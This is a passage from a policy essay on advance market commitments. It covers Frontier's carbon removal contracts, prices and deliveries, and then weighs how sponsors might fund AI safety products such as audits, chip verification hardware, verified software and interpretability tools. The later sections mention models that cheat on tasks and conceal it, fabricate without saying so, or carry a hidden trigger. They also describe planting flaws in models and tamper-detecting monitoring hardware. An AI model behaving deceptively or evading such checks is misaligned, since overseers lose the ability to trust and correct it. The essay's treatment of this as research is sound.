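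After signing, the supplier must meet several conditions before it can deliver. Frontier's *Offtake agreement template* (2025) requires a protocol, a written method for measuring and verifying the tons. The supplier attaches a draft at signing and submits the final version, with Frontier's approval, at least 60 days before the planned start. A registry, which issues and tracks carbon credits, must accept the project and engage an outside verifier. An independent expert who has no other business with the supplier must also confirm that the yearly targets are technically feasible.

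The buyers pay the agreed price for each ton delivered. They also cover the cost of verification up to a yearly limit, which gives the supplier less reason to skimp on checks. A supplier that produces less than planned delivers the buyers' share of what it did produce and explains the shortfall. The buyers can cancel if deliveries fall below an agreed minimum. If the project starts late, the supplier can extend the deadline once, by up to six months, without the buyers' consent. If the supplier breaks the terms and stored carbon escapes as a result, the supplier must offer replacement tons or refund the buyers.

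Latitude Media described the template as more lenient on shortfalls, delays and damages than offtake agreements in other industries. Vaulted soon fell behind schedule. It was due to deliver 18,000 tons under its offtake by the end of 2024, but it delivered only 12,000 tons to all its customers that year, which was still more than any other carbon removal company delivered.

Frontier wants suppliers to find new customers, but one clause may work against this. If a supplier sells tons to someone else for less, the price to Frontier's buyers falls to match. This protects the buyers from overpaying, but it also makes it expensive for the supplier to offer a new customer a discount. The clause does not apply when the other customer buys a much larger volume, and optional wording ends it once the supplier has raised the money for its plant.

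### Criteria without a right to be paid

Frontier publishes eight criteria for the technologies it buys:

| Criterion | Condition |
|---|---|
| Durability | Stores carbon for more than 1,000 years |
| Physical footprint | Does not compete for arable land |
| Cost | Has a path to less than $100 a ton |
| Capacity | Has a path to more than 0.5 billion tons a year |
| Net negativity | Removes as much carbon as possible after subtracting its own emissions |
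| Additionality | Removes carbon that would otherwise have stayed in the air |
| Verifiability | Has a path to rigorous and transparent measurement |
| Safety and regulation | Works towards high safety, legal and environmental standards |

Several of these are forecasts. Nobody can test whether a machine that now removes carbon at $500 a ton will one day do it for $100, whereas a laboratory could test whether a pneumococcal vaccine produced enough antibodies.

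Frontier's cost forecasts have changed considerably. In January 2026, Frontier (2026) was increasingly confident that crushing alkaline rock and leaving it in piles to absorb carbon dioxide could cost less than $80 a ton. Five months later, its estimate was $80 to $120. It now expects direct air capture, in which machines remove carbon dioxide from the air, to cost $200 to $300 a ton even at large scale. That is at least twice the limit in the published criteria, yet the buyers signed a direct air capture offtake as recently as 2025. Frontier may have been more hopeful about costs when it made these deals. Either way, a condition that depends on cost forecasts is hard to write into a contract that a supplier could enforce.

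A company that meets all eight criteria still has no right to a contract. Frontier also considers whether the team can carry out its plan, whether the portfolio already has enough of that method, and whether an order would speed up the company or the field. It may put off a good candidate because Frontier's own staff are busy with other methods. Since 2022 it has examined more than 500 companies and supported just over 50. Under the vaccine scheme, by contrast, the assessment committee only had to decide whether a vaccine met the specification.

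Because Frontier negotiates with each supplier, it can pay low-cost suppliers less than high-cost ones, whereas the vaccine sponsors probably paid both the same. When Frontier's buyers signed their first two direct air capture offtakes in November 2023, Smart Energy Decisions' *Stripe, Spotify Sign Two Offtake Agreements* reported $20 million for 45,500 tons from CarbonCapture and $26.6 million for 26,900 tons from Heirloom. That is about $440 and $989 a ton. A single price high enough for Heirloom would have added $25 million to the cost of CarbonCapture's tons, while a price of $440 would probably have excluded Heirloom. Frontier can also reject a product that technically meets the criteria but looks like a dead end, and it can change its mind as evidence comes in.

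This freedom leaves suppliers uncertain, because a founder deciding whether to start a company cannot tell from the published criteria whether Frontier will ever buy from it. Applicants also have the same incentive as grant applicants to make their projects look promising, although the buyers lose little on an offtake if a supplier fails to deliver what it promised. Outsiders cannot easily check Frontier's judgment, because Frontier keeps offtake applications confidential and publishes only a summary of the deals it signs. A group of companies can spend its own money this way, but a government would probably face complaints from suppliers that met the published criteria and got nothing.

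### Is this still an AMC?

Frontier's founders met every two weeks in 2021 with economists who had developed the AMC, including Rachel Glennerster and Christopher Snyder. At one meeting, an economist asked, "Is this even an AMC?" because a textbook AMC would pay for the finished product, carbon removal at under $100 a ton, whereas Frontier pays for expensive early tons from companies that might reach that price. The group decided that Frontier's approach was close enough to an AMC.

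It is also doubtful that Frontier is an AMC because an AMC is supposed to bind the sponsor before suppliers invest. The buyers' overall pledge comes early and is open to any supplier, but no supplier can enforce it. The offtake is enforceable, but it comes later and names one company, so it resembles an ordinary advance purchase. Purists who don't count Operation Warp Speed as an AMC would have to exclude Frontier for the same reason.

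The offtake deals well with hold-up at the construction stage because it fixes the price before the supplier builds its plant. It doesn't protect the money the supplier spent on research before negotiating. For that, the supplier depends on Frontier's reputation for paying generously and on the prepurchase, which covers some early costs directly. A sponsor that copied Frontier without a similar reputation, or without early funding, would offer inventors much less than an AMC does.

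### Measuring a ton

For every method, the supplier starts with the gross amount of carbon dioxide removed, then subtracts the emissions it caused along the way and an allowance for uncertainty. In a hypothetical example, a plant captures 1,000 tons but causes 150 tons of emissions through its electricity use and construction. If the protocol also deducts 50 tons for measurement error, the plant can sell 800 tons.

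The gross quantity is easiest to measure in a closed system such as direct air capture, because the carbon dioxide passes through a pipe on its way underground and a meter can record how much goes in. Frontier (2023) called this method straightforward to verify.

In an open system such as enhanced rock weathering, suppliers have to estimate how much carbon they remove, because it does not pass through a pipe where it could be metered. The supplier spreads crushed rock on farmland, where it reacts slowly with rainwater containing dissolved carbon dioxide. The carbon ends up as bicarbonate, a dissolved salt, which washes through the soil into rivers and eventually the sea. The supplier samples the soil to measure how much rock has dissolved, and uses that to estimate how much carbon has been removed. This estimate can be too high because strong acids already in the soil can dissolve the rock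 without removing any carbon dioxide, and because the soil can hold the dissolved minerals for a time or new clays can trap them. Measurements of the solid soil and of the water in it also do not always agree.

Ocean alkalinity enhancement depends even more on models. Planetary, a supplier on the Canadian coast, dissolves alkaline minerals and releases them through existing outlets, such as those for power plant cooling water (Frontier, 2025). The treated seawater then absorbs more carbon dioxide from the air, but across a wide area as the water mixes and moves. Sensors measure conditions around the outlet, and a computer model calculates how much extra carbon dioxide the sea has absorbed. Dissolving the minerals first removes one source of error, since nobody has to estimate where and when they dissolve. Some of the added alkalinity may still turn back into solid minerals near the outlet,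 and researchers do not yet know how often this happens.

Suppliers of these methods take more measurements than they will eventually need, to find out how large the errors are. Frontier wants them to rely more on models later, because hand sampling and delicate sensors are too expensive to use on a large scale. But an error in a widely used model would affect every supplier that relied on it.

When Frontier launched, no independent registry or protocol existed for permanent carbon removal, so Frontier's staff had to work out what counted as a ton each time a supplier made its first delivery. By June 2026, registries had verified deliveries for all the main methods, including the open ones. Frontier contributed to this by paying for research on measurement and requiring suppliers to share data.

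A buyer can therefore sign contracts before anyone has settled how to test the product, as long as payment waits for an agreed test. The supplier bears the resulting risk, because it signs with only a draft of the rules and Frontier must approve the final version. Even after deliveries start, the registry can recommend a stricter protocol, and if Frontier agrees, the supplier must comply at its own expense. The change does not apply to tons already delivered, or to removal work already completed or submitted for review. The vaccine committee, by contrast, could never tighten its standard.

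### What the buyers have received

By October 2026, according to Frontier's *Progress*, the buyers had contracted $679 million for 1,835,427 tons, an average of about $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5%, worth about $34 million at the average price. The buyers therefore still hold most of the contracted money, and will keep it if the suppliers fail to deliver.

Prices vary widely between deals:

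| Supplier | Method | Signed | Tons | Price per ton | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarbonCapture | Direct air capture | November 2023 | 45,500 | $440 | By 2028 |
| Heirloom | Direct air capture | November 2023 | 26,900 | $989 | By 2030 |
| Vaulted Deep | Waste injected into wells | May 2024 | 152,480 | $382 | 2024–2027 |
| Planetary | Ocean alkalinity | August 2025 | 115,211 | $272 | 2026–2030 |
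| NULIFE | Bio-oil stored in salt caverns | December 2025 | 122,000 | $362 | 2026–2030 |
| 44.01 | Carbon dioxide turned to rock underground | October 2026 | 20,932 | $559 | 2028–2031 |

The newest of these deals is with 44.01, a company founded in Oman. Gulam (2026), in *Oman's 44.01 secures $11.7mn carbon-removal offtake deals*, calls it Frontier's first purchase of carbon removal by this method. More precisely, it is the first offtake, since the buyers made a prepurchase in 2025 from Cella, which uses a similar method. The deal equals less than 2% of the $679 million, so it makes little difference whether Frontier's October total includes it.

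Contracts signed since November 2025 cost an average of about $415 a ton, compared with $363 for earlier ones. This is weak evidence about whether the technology is getting cheaper, because Frontier keeps adding new methods that are still at an early and expensive stage. A better test would be to compare the prices in each supplier's first and second contracts.

The delivery figure is low partly because some projects take time to deliver. Frontier (2024) announced a $48.6 million deal with Stockholm Exergi, which is adding carbon capture to a heating plant in Sweden and is due to start deliveries in 2028. Rock weathering also takes time after the rock is spread. In 2024 the supplier Lithos spread 300,000 tons of rock, which it expects to yield 75,000 tons of removal as the rock dissolves.

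But many suppliers missed their delivery dates or contracted volumes in 2025. Registries took longer than expected to verify tons, equipment performed worse as suppliers scaled it up, and some companies had to wait for underground storage to open. Frontier warns that some tons may never be delivered. Its head of deployment had told Latitude Media in 2024 that suppliers would not deliver on time and in full.

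Deliveries are at least growing fast. Only 1,716 tons had arrived by mid-2024. Suppliers delivered about 23,000 tons in 2025, and 63,800 of the 91,837 tons delivered so far have come since November 2025. Frontier (2025) reported that NULIFE had supplied more than half of its prepurchase before it won an offtake. In 2025 Frontier's suppliers began building plants and other projects that should eventually remove 1.4 million tons a year, more than twice the capacity they had started the year before. Capacity under construction is a useful sign but a less reliable one than deliveries, especially in an industry that has already had trouble scaling up.

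Even 1.4 million tons a year is less than 0.03% of the 5 billion needed. Frontier says it buys removal to find out which methods work and make them cheaper, so tons are a poor measure of its success. That is reasonable for a fund of this size, but it means most of the benefit depends on someone else buying far more later.

### How much Frontier caused

The evidence on additionality is thinner than for the vaccine. Frontier's buyers were the first customers for 26 of the 33 companies with prepurchases by January 2025, and the first to sign an offtake with 9 of 11 companies. In an anonymous survey of its 44 suppliers, 97% of founders said Frontier had sped up their companies, and 83% said it had done so significantly. Among the newest group with prepurchases, 67% said Frontier's launch had played a part in their decision to start a carbon removal company.

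These survey answers come from companies that Frontier chose and paid, and that may hope for more orders. The survey left out applicants that Frontier turned down, some of which may have done just as well. Nobody has made a comparison like the one between the pneumococcal and rotavirus vaccines. Still, Frontier's role as first customer is stronger evidence of its effect than a survey answer. A company with no other buyers and a binding order for tens of millions of dollars has probably built something sooner than it would have without the order.

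Growth in the wider market is weaker evidence, because another company was buying much more.

### Microsoft and the problem of demand

Microsoft made up about 90% of the carbon removal market in 2025, according to CDR.fyi figures cited in ESG Today's *Microsoft Pauses Carbon Removal Purchases*. Microsoft's *Updating our Carbon Removal Portfolio* (2026) lists contracts for more than 78 million tons since June 2023, over forty times Frontier's total. This comparison exaggerates the difference because Microsoft also buys nature-based removal, which generally cannot meet Frontier's 1,000-year storage requirement.

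In April 2026, Microsoft staff told some developers that the company was pausing purchases, in one case giving financial reasons, according to two unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026). Three days later, Microsoft's chief sustainability officer said that the programme "has not ended", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Rejects Speculation It’s Axing Its Carbon Business (2)* (2026). That statement left open whether new purchases had paused, since the programme could continue without them.

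In Axios' *Carbon removal leader say Microsoft pause isn't a death blow* (2026), Giana Amador, head of the industry group Carbon Removal Alliance, said the industry would survive Microsoft's pause. Microsoft had already committed to tens of millions of tons, many of which suppliers had yet to deliver. Those commitments help suppliers that hold contracts, but a company still looking for its first large customer has lost its best prospect for as long as the pause lasts.

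Frontier has long said that its greatest worry is too little demand. It says more than 350 companies have started buying carbon removal since 2022, but together they have bought less than 4 million tons. In 2024 its head of deployment thought the industry would need about $20 billion a year by 2030. Frontier's entire commitment, spread over almost two decades, is less than a tenth of that annual sum. Its founder admits in Works in Progress that Frontier could be a "bridge to nowhere" unless governments create a market.

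### The 2026 extension

In June 2026, two months after the reports about Microsoft, Frontier announced another $915 million from Stripe, Google, Shopify, Salesforce, H&M Group and the AI company Anthropic. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) gives the new total as $1.8 billion. That is slightly less than the new money plus the original fund, which Latitude Media put at over $1 billion in 2024, after several companies had joined. Some earlier pledges may have shrunk or lapsed. Frontier no longer lists Meta, one of the founding buyers, as a member.

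The new money will go mainly to 10 to 15 large projects, with contracts of eight to ten years that can run until 2040. If Frontier spent all of it on these projects, each would receive between $61 million and $92 million on average, more than Vaulted's whole offtake. The buyers may take a large enough share of a company's output for it to commit to a full-size plant. Frontier will still make small purchases from newer companies. Concentrating the money makes sense if the first four years showed which methods deserve it, but each mistake will cost more.

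Every new deal must also have a credible route to lasting demand, so that public policy is funding the removal by the time the contract ends. Frontier has in mind three kinds of policy: governments could let polluters meet legal limits by buying removal, write removal into existing industrial rules (such as by requiring limestone in wastewater treatment), or pay for it directly through procurement and subsidies. Frontier will favour places that have passed such laws or seem likely to. It names nine jurisdictions with some demand-side legislation, including Denmark, Japan, the EU and the United States. Removing a billion tons or more a year, however, would cost hundreds of billions of dollars annually.

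This condition serves the same purpose as the tail price in the vaccine contracts, but less securely. Vaccine suppliers had Gavi to pay most of the tail price, but Frontier's suppliers have no such buyer yet. Frontier can choose projects in countries where one seems likely to appear, but it cannot bind a government to pay in 2040.

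## Choosing a safety product that can be bought by the unit

The vaccine sponsors and Frontier's buyers both pay for things they can count. Each dose goes to one child, and two companies cannot both claim the same ton of carbon removal. Much of AI safety does not come in units like these. If a researcher publishes a better way to detect when a model is lying, every developer can use it without leaving less for the others, which makes it what economists call a non-rival good. Some parts of AI do come in units. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that anyone can copy data and algorithms and share them around the world, whereas computer chips are physical objects that an owner can withhold. A sponsor that wants to use an AMC has to find a safety product that can be counted and withheld, as chips can.

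### Why a published method leaves nothing to count

Suppose a company spends $20 million on a method that makes models harder to attack, and a sponsor has promised a top-up of $1 million for each model that uses it. The company publishes the method, and thirty developers adopt it. None of them buys anything, so the sponsor has no sale to top up. The sponsor could pay for each adoption instead, but developers keep much of their training secret, so adoptions would be hard to verify. The company could also inflate the count cheaply by applying the method to dozens of small models that nobody uses. To inflate its sales in the same way, a vaccine maker would have to manufacture every extra dose and find a country willing to take it.

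Selling licences to a secret method would restore a countable unit, but the fee would exclude some developers who could otherwise have used the method for free. The vaccine contracts limited this harm by capping the tail price. Copying a method costs almost nothing, so the equivalent tail price would be about zero. Copying also requires no factory, so the sponsor would not need to link payment to production capacity.

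That leaves only the invention to pay for, and a prize is a simpler way to pay for it. In the example, a $30 million prize for publishing a method that works would cover the company's costs, and all thirty developers could use the result for free. In the Works in Progress guide to starting an AMC, one of Frontier's founders suggests a prize or a patent when a product will spread on its own once invented. In a 2023 guide to pull funding, the Center for Global Development recommends prizes when the sponsor can recognize a solution but nobody has yet disclosed one. With no paying users, though, the sponsor has to judge the method for itself.

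The sponsor could buy an existing patent and let everyone use the invention. Kremer (1997), in *Patent Buy-Outs*, proposed that a government use an auction to estimate what a patent is worth to private firms, then pay the inventor that amount times a markup. The markup, perhaps two, would reflect how much more a typical invention is worth to society than to its owner. The government would put most of the patents into the public domain but sell a few to the highest bidder, so that firms had a reason to bid what they thought the patents were worth. Kremer warned that bidders might collude.

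Kremer thought patent buyouts might suit drugs particularly well, but they look less suitable for AI safety. Many safety methods have no patent to buy. If a method is patented but most of its benefit goes to people who never use it, firms might bid only $2 million for a patent worth $200 million to society. If the sponsor paid twice that bid, the inventor would get $4 million, so the sponsor would have to estimate the social value some other way.

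### Units that a sponsor could count

Some safety work does use up something for each customer, such as an engineer's time or a physical part. In an audit, for example, an outside team examines one model and has to repeat most of the work for the next. A sponsor could top up the fee for each completed audit. But the number of audits would not show how thorough the auditors were, or whether the developer fixed the problems they found. The developer might also change the model the following week. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, nobody can currently be very confident that an evaluation result came from the model in question, or that the developer did not change the model afterwards.

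A sponsor could also pay a supplier for each model that the supplier's tool covers for a year. Copying the tool costs nothing, so the sponsor would be paying for the work of adapting it whenever a developer changes a model's design. The contract would need to define a model, because a developer could otherwise present ten slightly different versions as ten models. Even an accurate count would not show whether the tool's results were correct or whether anyone acted on them.

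The Belfer Center has proposed something similar for quantum computers. The US government would commit a total sum to pay for researchers' use of the machines, and an industry body would help set the specifications and rates each year. Yearly revision suits a product that changes quickly, but it also brings back some of the hold-up problem, because a company that has already built its machine does not know next year's rate.

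Devices that fit onto AI chips are the closest thing in AI safety to doses of vaccine, because each one costs money to make and an inspector can count them. But counting them doesn't establish whether the owner keeps them switched on, whether they resist tampering, or what the owner does with chips that have none.

Formally verified software comes with a computer-checkable mathematical proof that the code meets a precise specification. Each proof takes work, so a sponsor could pay for each component that a supplier verifies. But anyone can copy a verified component, so the sponsor would buy each one only once, and the scheme would amount to a list of small prizes. The number of components is also a poor measure of their importance, and it does not show whether the supplier proved the right thing. For example, a proof that a login program never crashes does not show that it keeps intruders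 out.

### Which qualities a contract can cover

A sponsor can write the missing qualities into the contract only if they are contractible, which means that the two sides can describe them before the work starts and a court or another outsider can verify them afterwards. It is not enough for the two sides to know the truth, because a sponsor and an auditor may both know that an audit was careless without being able to prove it.

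According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2016), it may be impossible in research both to specify an invention in advance and to prove afterwards how good it is. The 2016 prize went to Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström for their work on contracts. Hart, with Sanford Grossman and John Moore, studied what people can do when a contract has to leave important things out. Their answer was to choose carefully who makes the decisions that the contract does not settle.

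The academy gives the example of a researcher who develops a technology for a company. If the researcher is an employee on a fixed salary, the company owns the invention, and the researcher earns the same whether it is good or bad. An independent researcher who owns the invention can charge more for a better one, and so has more reason to improve it. But this researcher can also bargain harder if other customers want the invention, and may therefore make it less suited to the original company. A firm selling interpretability tools might likewise design them for everyday debugging, which has many customers, even if that made them worse at finding rare and dangerous flaws.

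The copayment in an AMC also leaves it to the user to turn down a useless product. This protects the sponsor only if the user cares about the aspects of quality that the contract doesn't specify. For example, a developer that wants an audit mainly to reassure the public may prefer one that is easy to pass.

Suppliers may also save money in ways that lower quality. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's *The Proper Scope of Government* compares private contractors with government employees, using prisons as its main example. In their model, a private contractor has a stronger incentive than a government employee both to improve quality and to cut costs. The contractor typically cuts costs too far because it ignores the harm to aspects of quality that the contract does not cover.

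Larger payments can make this worse. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when people divide their effort between two tasks and the buyer can measure only one, paying more for the measured task can draw effort away from the other. The buyer may do better with a flat fee.

Suppose an audit consists of standard tests and open-ended investigation, and the sponsor can count only the tests. Each kind of work produces value of $100,000 times the square root of the days spent on it, so the early days are worth more than the later ones. If the sponsor pays per test, the auditor works for 100 days, all of them on tests, and produces $1 million of value. Splitting the 100 days equally between the two kinds of work would have produced $1.41 million.

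Now the sponsor pays the same total as a flat fee. The auditor stops after 60 days, 40% fewer than under payment per test, but has no financial reason to prefer tests and splits the time equally. The audit is worth $1.10 million, about 10% more than before. If the flat fee bought fewer than 50 days of work, payment per test would be better. The example assumes that the auditor takes some pride in the work or has a reputation to protect, since an auditor with neither might take the fee and do almost nothing.

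The vaccine sponsors could safely pay a large sum for each dose because their specification and WHO's quality checks covered most of what made a dose valuable. An AI safety sponsor can do the same only where counting and testing the units covers most of a product's value. For other products, it would do better to use grants or to choose suppliers whose judgment it trusts, as Frontier does.

### Five questions to ask about a product

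The Works in Progress guide sets three conditions for an AMC. Uncertainty about finding a buyer must be what holds suppliers back. The sponsor must be able to describe the product at least partly, without knowing who is best placed to make it. And the product must still need help after someone invents it, until a lasting market can take over. With the problem of checking quality added, these conditions lead to five questions that a sponsor can ask about any safety product:

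1. Do informed people agree that the product would help? If they don't, research grants are a better use of the money, because researchers can change direction as they learn.
2. Is demand missing? Snyder told Statecraft that Alzheimer's disease and cancer are poor targets for an AMC even though the need is enormous, because a successful drug would already earn a fortune. The same would be true of a safety product that developers were eager to buy at a price that covered its cost.
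3. Can a third party check the result? If only the sponsor's own experts can judge it, suppliers have to trust those experts before they invest.
4. Will the need outlast development? A supplier that needs three years to build a product has to believe that the specification will still describe something useful when it finishes.
5. Are there several possible suppliers? Snyder said that 20 or 30 would bring competition and low prices, but that the pneumococcal designers really had only one viable supplier and had to be much more careful. If the sponsor already knows who should make the product, an ordinary contract is simpler.

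The answers for four kinds of safety product are matters of judgment, but they differ enough to be useful:

| Question | Interpretability tools | Robustness improvements | Hardware that verifies chip use | Formally verified software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need agreed? | Yes, but not the best approach | Yes | Mostly, among people who want checkable rules for AI | Yes for security software, unclear for models |
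| Is demand missing? | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Can a third party check it? | Yes for finding planted flaws, rarely for explanations | Yes for known attacks, no for future ones | Yes for basic functions, harder for tamper resistance | Yes for the proof, no for the choice of specification |
| Will the need last? | Doubtful for any one method | Yes, but attacks change | Probably | Probably |
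| Are there several suppliers? | Probably | Probably | Perhaps for add-on devices, few for chips | Probably |
| What could a sponsor count? | Models covered for a year | Models or safeguards maintained for a year | Devices installed | Components verified |

Developers have some reason to pay for interpretability and robustness, since a model that fails in public loses customers, so demand for both is only partly missing. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, lists the flaws that remain in frontier systems, including vulnerability to attacks that manipulate them into taking unintended actions. Developers will fix some of these flaws without a subsidy, so a sponsor would have to target the improvements they would otherwise skip.

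Interpretability looks weakest on whether the need will last. In *AI safety prizes* (July 2026), Delaney warned that a prize for a particular approach could be much less relevant within a year, citing the declining interest in sparse autoencoders, a technique that tries to break a model's internal activity into meaningful parts. A sponsor can reduce this risk by specifying a task rather than a technique. For instance, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for working out the hidden trigger in a model they had tampered with. Anyone could enter with any method, and the organisers knew the right answer.

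### Verification hardware

Hardware that verifies how AI chips are used comes out best in the table, and Delaney also considers it the most promising category. The Institute for Progress describes a design in which a second processor sits beside the AI chip in an enclosure that detects tampering. The processor can prove cryptographically how much computing went into training a model, or that the model passed a certain safety test, without revealing the model. If someone interferes with the enclosure, the system erases its secrets and the chip stops working.

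The institute doubts that the market will produce this technology by itself, because none of the usual companies has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. It also expects the technology to arrive too late for the data centres built over the next few years, which it thinks will contain most of the AI hardware of the future. That would make devices that fit onto existing equipment especially valuable. Delaney suggests an AMC for a set number of devices that make a data centre "inference-only", meaning it can run models but not train new ones. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has argued for converting data centres in this way.

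The technology is not yet ready for such an order. O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on a 2024 workshop of specialists, list several unsolved problems. The devices may have to withstand attacks by governments, must not leak trade secrets, and have to work with many kinds of chips and networks. Metering a carbon removal plant is easier because nobody with a government's resources is trying to falsify the readings.

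Push funding could come first. The Institute for Progress proposes a three-year programme of around $30 million to produce a prototype that works in realistic conditions, after which industry would take over. The Center for Global Development's guide recommends AMCs when the ability to develop a product and make it at scale already exists, so the end of such a programme would be a good time to offer one.

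This sequence also solves part of the copying problem. The institute wants the design to be open so that outside experts can look for hidden weaknesses, which means anyone could copy it. Grants would pay for the design, and the AMC would pay for each device manufactured. Several manufacturers could compete to make the devices without having invented anything.

Competition would be harder to achieve if the safeguards had to be built into the chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few companies dominate the supply chain, with Nvidia designing the chips, TSMC making them, and ASML supplying much of the equipment. A sponsor would then bargain with a near-monopolist, as the pneumococcal sponsors did. Even an add-on device may need the chip designer's cooperation, because the institute's design connects it to the path that data takes through the chip.

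The usual test of a product, whether users will pay for it, also works badly here. A data centre owner might refuse a device because it is unreliable, or because it works and would stop the owner from doing something profitable. O'Gara and colleagues think some companies might welcome the hardware if it let them sell chips in countries where export controls would otherwise prevent sales. For many others, demand would have to come from a law or an international agreement.

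### Verified software

Formally verified software is the easiest candidate to check. Delaney observes that verifying a mathematical proof is far easier than producing one. A computer can check the proof, so the sponsor and the supplier have little to argue about after delivery.

A commitment to buy proofs has to specify beforehand what the supplier must prove. This is feasible for ordinary programs with a clear job, such as the code that decides who may copy a model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned). Engineers can list the permitted actions and ask for a proof that the program allows no others. Defining a harmful answer precisely is much harder, so a sponsor could buy proofs about the software around a model long before it could buy a proof that the model itself is safe.

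The sponsor could also pay for upkeep. Whenever programmers change a verified component, someone has to check that the proof still holds and repair it if it does not. A yearly payment for each component in use would cover this work, whereas a prize would leave components without support after the first version.

Delaney also suggests prizes for zero-knowledge proofs, which let a data centre prove a fact about its computing without revealing the underlying data. The Institute for Progress says these proofs are still far too expensive for AI. A sponsor could therefore specify the claim to prove and the maximum cost of proving it. But a better proof technique is easy to copy, so a prize would probably suit it better than a payment for each proof.

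### Other proposals from 2026

Some donors expect AI safety to receive far more money soon and need to decide how to spend it. In April 2026, *Manifund Essay Prize* (Austin, 2026) announced a contest for essays on managing a "coming torrent of funding" from sources including OpenAI's new foundation and share sales at AI companies.

One entry proposed an AMC much like the vaccine scheme. Donors would write a specification for a product such as an interpretability tool, an audit service or a secure computing cluster, and top up the price of the first purchases by AI developers. According to the essay, these products fall between research and business, so neither grants nor ordinary sales support them well. The proposal measures purchases in dollars of usage, so a supplier could earn more by making its tool run longer or by encouraging developers to run it unnecessarily. Paying for each model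 covered would reduce both incentives.

Another proposal starts with the value of each result. PulseAugur's *AI safety advocates propose prize money to spur innovation* summarises the general idea, which is to offer large rewards for outcomes such as a lower risk that someone steals a model's weights. Open contests would first collect suggestions for outcomes. Safety researchers would then value them, perhaps by dividing an imaginary budget, and might decide that a tool for tracing a model's internal steps was worth $1.2 billion. Lawyers and economists would work out which outcomes a contract could cover.

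Valuing several outcomes before choosing one would help a sponsor avoid committing to the wrong product, much as Kremer and colleagues suggested making diseases compete for an AMC. But a valuable outcome may still be hard to verify. Under the proposal, independent forecasters might judge how much a security measure had reduced the risk of theft. A supplier would then have to invest without knowing what the forecasters would conclude, and there might never be a theft to show whether they were right.

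Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution in enough detail for a technical prize. He considers offering perhaps billions of dollars to whoever solves it, if a varied panel of researchers agreed that the problem was solved. But he expects progress to come in many small steps, which a single prize at the end would reward poorly. Smaller prizes for the best papers would take up a lot of experts' time, and researchers might write what they thought the judges wanted to read.

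He also warns that prizes encourage researchers to keep their work secret, even failures that could save others time. Smaller payments along the way, on condition that researchers share their findings, would reduce this problem and help those who cannot afford to work for years on the chance of winning. Such payments may achieve more than an AMC for safety knowledge that everyone could use at once, even though they give the sponsor no units to count.

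## Writing a specification for an interpretability tool

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that Congress fund interpretability through grants, prizes and AMCs, among other means, but says that standard measures of interpretability may be premature. That would be a problem for an AMC, which needs a specification, though not for a grant-maker.

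An interpretability tool needs a different specification for each purpose a buyer might have. A developer whose model has caused an incident wants a true explanation of why it happened. A company about to deploy a model wants a correct prediction of how it will behave. A safety team may mainly want to find hidden flaws, such as a habit of cheating on tasks and concealing it.

### Prediction and explanation

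A tester can score a tool's predictions without knowing anything about the model's internal workings. The tool forecasts how the model will act in situations the supplier has not seen, and the tester runs the model to check. Rare behaviour is harder to score. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000, a tool that always forecasts good behaviour is right 99.9% of the time, so the specification has to require a separate score for the bad conversations.

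A tool can also predict well for the wrong reason. In 2023, OpenAI researchers automated the labelling of neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, and scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that a label can pass this test by describing something that merely tends to occur when the neuron is active, and then fail on different data.

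To check an explanation, researchers can change the internal state it describes and watch what the model does. Anthropic tried this after asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its analysis suggested that the model worked out "Texas" before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

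A specification could require that such interventions confirm, say, 90% of a random sample of the tool's explanations. This would be expensive, because each prompt takes a lot of skilled work. People could also dispute the results, because a state that looks like the model's belief might only be a record of its instructions, and the model could respond to the intervention the same way in either case.

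### Why a convincing explanation can be false

Natural language autoencoders produce explanations in ordinary English without this work. Anthropic introduced them in May 2026, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. One copy of a model turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a short text, and another copy produces a reconstruction of the snapshot from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match between the reconstruction and the original. In three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

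Šekrst and Geld argue that a good match between the rebuilt snapshot and the original does not make the text true. Suppose the text reports that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the part about the words to rebuild the snapshot. Someone could replace the claim about bad news with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score would change only as much as the new wording changed the rebuilt snapshot, whether or not the claim was true.

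Anthropic's measurements give this argument some support. When the researchers deleted single claims about the input from the texts, deleting a true claim worsened the match more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim that was close to the truth also worsened the match more than deleting an unrelated one, and the share of invented claims did not fall with training. The researchers did not test claims about the model's reasoning this way. Those are harder to check than claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the transcript.

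The same tool can still be good at finding flaws. Its texts suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian. That led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. A clue like this can be worth paying for even if some details are wrong, because the auditor confirms the flaw by other means.

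Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested these tools on auditing tasks, such as catching a model that makes something up without saying so. Every score improved early in training, but long training could make some auditing scores worse. If a contract paid for a close match, a supplier would have reason to keep training after the tool had become less useful to auditors.

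### Planting flaws and looking for them

Finding hidden flaws is the easiest purpose to write into a contract, because a tester can plant a flaw and check whether an auditor identifies it correctly. The tester trains a model organism, which is a model with a known flaw, and gives it to the auditor, who does not know what the flaw is.

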